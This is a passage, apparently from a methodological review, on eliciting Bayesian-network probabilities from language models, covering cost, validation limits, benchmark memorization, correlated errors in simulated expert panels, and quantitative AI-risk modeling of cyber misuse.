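Asking a language model instead of experts does save time on elicitation. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, built a network with eight nodes and 99 free numbers to predict whether Indian patients with diabetes would consult an Ayurvedic doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as 100 invented patients, such as a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh, and the computer averaged the answers after dropping the highest and lowest tenth. This took 8,601 requests, two hours and about \$6, or six cents per free number. The pollinator study took about ten hours of experts' time per free number.

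Asking a language model for probabilities does not reduce the work of checking them. To confirm a probability of 70% to within five percentage points, an analyst needs about 320 real cases for that one row of the table. An expert could review the table instead, but judging whether 70% is right takes much the same knowledge as supplying it, and experts tend to accept a computer's draft. A sensitivity analysis shows which entries to check first.

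Rahul and Chowdhury reviewed their tables by hand and found nothing that needed much correction. They also tested whether the network agreed with 11 predictions from psychological theories of health behaviour, and report that seven held. But Gemini's training data probably covered those theories, so agreement may show only that it can reproduce them. In a further step they call refinement, they draw 100,000 artificial patients from the finished network and estimate the tables again from these. This adds a little random error but no information about real patients. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the network with real customers. They still recommend raising patients' confidence and changing community attitudes together, which the network predicts would increase the share with a high intention to consult by about 15 percentage points.

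Published networks are also an imperfect test. The bnRep networks are public, and Nafar and colleagues concede that the models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorized a published table would do well on the test but could still fail on a new problem. GPT-4o also wrote most of the node descriptions from the original papers, so the descriptions could contain hints about the probabilities.

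The published tables are not always correct either. The bnRep collection records whether each network's probabilities came from data, experts, established knowledge, a mixture of sources or an artificial example. Nafar and colleagues treat all these probabilities as the truth and do not report separate results for each kind of source. A small divergence shows that the model agrees with the experts if they filled in the table, but it shows nothing about the world if the example is artificial. Even so, *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a later method that gets its conditional probabilities directly from a language model, cites the study as validation of this kind of elicitation.

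Asking the same model many times does not replace a panel of independent experts. Nafar and colleagues found that up to five repeated answers made no meaningful difference to the overall results. Assigning the model different roles adds a little variety. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the panels received a summary of their answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

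Different models can also make the same mistake. One question was how much a ransomware victim pays, given that it pays. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is \$550,000. On each of two models, four of the five panel members started by multiplying these figures, which gives \$165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning and corrected it by rewording the question.

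Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, a panel of $n$ is worth as many independent members as

$$\frac{1}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 simulated patients provide about as much information as two independent ones. An analyst who set α to 100 because there were 100 simulated patients would give their answers far too much weight. If those answers had put the symptom at 70%, data from the hospital's five real patients would lower the estimate only to 68.6%.

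### Models of AI risk

Quantitative models of AI risk face the same problems in a severe form, because data are scarce and nobody knows which experts judge these risks well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) still lists large-scale calibrated expert judgement as future work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine Bayesian networks of cyberattacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the help of AI. They approached 43 security experts, and the nine who accepted gave estimates for only one network, on ransomware attacks against small companies. That network alone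 required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect in five different roles, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware network, which the model also covered, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues compared the experts' estimates with one another and with the model's, but had no actual outcomes to check them against, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.
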